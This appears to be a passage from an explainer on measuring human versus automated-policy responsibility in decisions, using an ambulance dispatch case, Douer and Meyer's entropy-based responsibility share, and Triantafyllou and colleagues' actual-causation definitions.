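Z is the final choice, and Y is the software's output, here the proposed hospital. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final choice before the proposal is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the proposal always determines the choice, H(Z|Y) is zero, and so is the person's share.

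For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose the policy proposes the trauma centre and the general hospital each half the time, and the commander overrides 2% of each kind of proposal. Before the proposal, the two hospitals are equally likely to be the final choice, so H(Z) is 1 bit. After it, the proposed hospital has a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, so H(Z|Y) is 0.14 bits and the commander's share is 14%.

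| How often she agrees | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share is larger than the percentage of choices she changes because her rare overrides are hard to predict from the proposal. The duty officer whose six clocks ran out together would have a share of zero if all her shifts went that way.

The measure does not show whether her influence was good. A commander who ignored the policy and tossed a coin would agree with it half the time and score 100%, while one who studied every case for five minutes and always agreed with the policy would score zero.

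In a model of an automated weapon with a human operator, Douer and Meyer found that the operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, measured by the distance between the two kinds of signal in standard deviations. The share could be the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only stop it. That result ignores time, which matters greatly to a commander with 20 seconds for each patient. The operator's share was higher if the operator and the machine's designers weighed mistakes very differently, because the operator then had reason to rely less on the machine.

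These are predictions for a perfectly rational person. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested them on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. In most conditions their measured share was close to the prediction. But when the students' own information was poor and the system was good, their measured share was 46%, compared with a predicted 12%. They were worse at telling good items from bad than the system alone, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. A service shouldn't treat a high human share as a target, because here it came from people relying too much on their own judgement.

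The measure averages many decisions, so it can't show what the commander contributed to patient 7's death. It also assumes that her habits and the policy stay the same, so an investigator should calculate it separately for each version of the policy. If her share over a year of logs is 1%, the service will find it hard to claim that she was an effective check. Douer and Meyer warn that overstating a person's responsibility can expose them to unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

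### When someone else would have made the same mistake

Counterfactual effects can seem strange when a backup would have made the same decision. Suppose, in another version of the case, that the policy sends patient 7 to the general hospital at 10:05 without approval, and that nobody can redirect the ambulance. If the policy had left him to the duty officer, she would have sent him to the same hospital at 10:07, relying on the same outdated bed count. He would have died either way, so the policy's choice has a total effect of zero, even though the policy sent him there.

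Work on "actual causation" tries to identify the actions that brought about a particular outcome. The simplest test, common in law, asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. The policy's choice fails this test, because of the duty officer. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a definition for sequences of decisions that handles such cases. It works in two steps:

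1. Find a set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome, with no unnecessary changes. Here, the policy leaves patient 7 to the officer, and she chooses the trauma centre.
2. Check what each decision-maker would have known in this changed history. If it is the same as what they really knew, their action is part of the cause. If it is different, their action is only a background condition.

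At 10:05, the policy has the same information in the actual and counterfactual histories, so its choice is a cause of the death, even though removing that choice alone would not have saved the patient. At 10:07, the patient had already left in reality, but in the counterfactual history he would have been waiting for the officer's decision. Her action is therefore only a condition of the death.

In a standard puzzle with the same structure, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock breaks it just before the second would have. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) compares the first child to a car's autopilot, the second to the driver supervising it, and the bottle to an injured pedestrian.

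Under other definitions, someone can be blamed for an outcome they had no control over. In an example from the 2022 paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's water. An assassin sees this and poisons his wine, and the man dies. An influential definition by Halpern and Pearl allows us to hold the assassin's choice fixed. With the poison in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the man, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the assassin would have seen that and poisoned the water instead. Under the newer definition, only the assassin's action is a cause.

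One established method calculates an actor's degree of responsibility from such causes by dividing the actor's part in a cause by the number of changes needed to prevent the outcome. The policy would get one half, because two changes were needed. It would also get one half if the policy, rather than the officer, would have repeated the mistake at 10:07. That is a poor result, because a tendency to repeat mistakes would lower the policy's score. The methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose don't count an actor's own later mistakes in its favour, so the policy would get the full 1 in the second case.

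The choice of definition can greatly affect how much responsibility is assigned. In simulated card games, correcting the older definitions for the problems above changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. It is also impractical to calculate exact degrees of responsibility for long sequences. Triantafyllou and Radanovic developed a faster search that gives approximate answers, but they found that even unlimited computing may not give a good approximation if the record contains too little information about the noise.

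### From a causal result to a finding

All these replays need a model of how patients and hospitals behave. The simulator that trained the policy may have contributed to the bad outcome, so an investigator needs a model from another source, checked against patients whose outcomes are known. For example, the simulator that overestimated how long the critical patient on the 50-minute drive could survive can't reproduce his death on the road. If two reasonable models disagree, the report should give both results.

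The result also depends on which alternative the investigator picks. From the 600 failed sepsis treatments, Triantafyllou and colleagues selected every alternative action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. They found 8,728, an average of about 15 per treatment. An investigator could blame the patient's death on the failure to take almost any one of these actions.

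A fair investigation should choose alternatives that were open to the decision-maker at the time and that she had some reason to consider. Sending patient 7 straight to the trauma centre is a doubtful alternative, because the commander had information that its burns unit was full. Telephoning the unit to check is a better one. The replay would then have to include the minutes spent on the call and the chance that nobody answered.

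A causal share is also different from a share of blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in the sepsis case might bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. They get this figure by adding the 0.446 that ran through the patient's condition to the clinician's own 0.157, then dividing by 0.82. They leave out the AI's 0.217 because the clinician may not have been expected to predict how the AI would respond.

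Foresight should matter, but the figure still assumes that the clinician should have known vasopressors were better. If the clinician had no reason to doubt the AI's recommendation, they lacked the knowledge that blame ordinarily requires and may deserve none. The other 26.5% is a reason to investigate the people who built, approved and monitored the AI, not to blame the AI.

A low share of responsibility doesn't clear anyone of blame. Suppose the log shows that the commander had four minutes for each patient and approved every proposal within a second. Her share by Douer and Meyer's measure is zero because she never changed a proposal, but she didn't use the time she had to check them. The investigator should ask her why, and what the service had told her to do with those four minutes.
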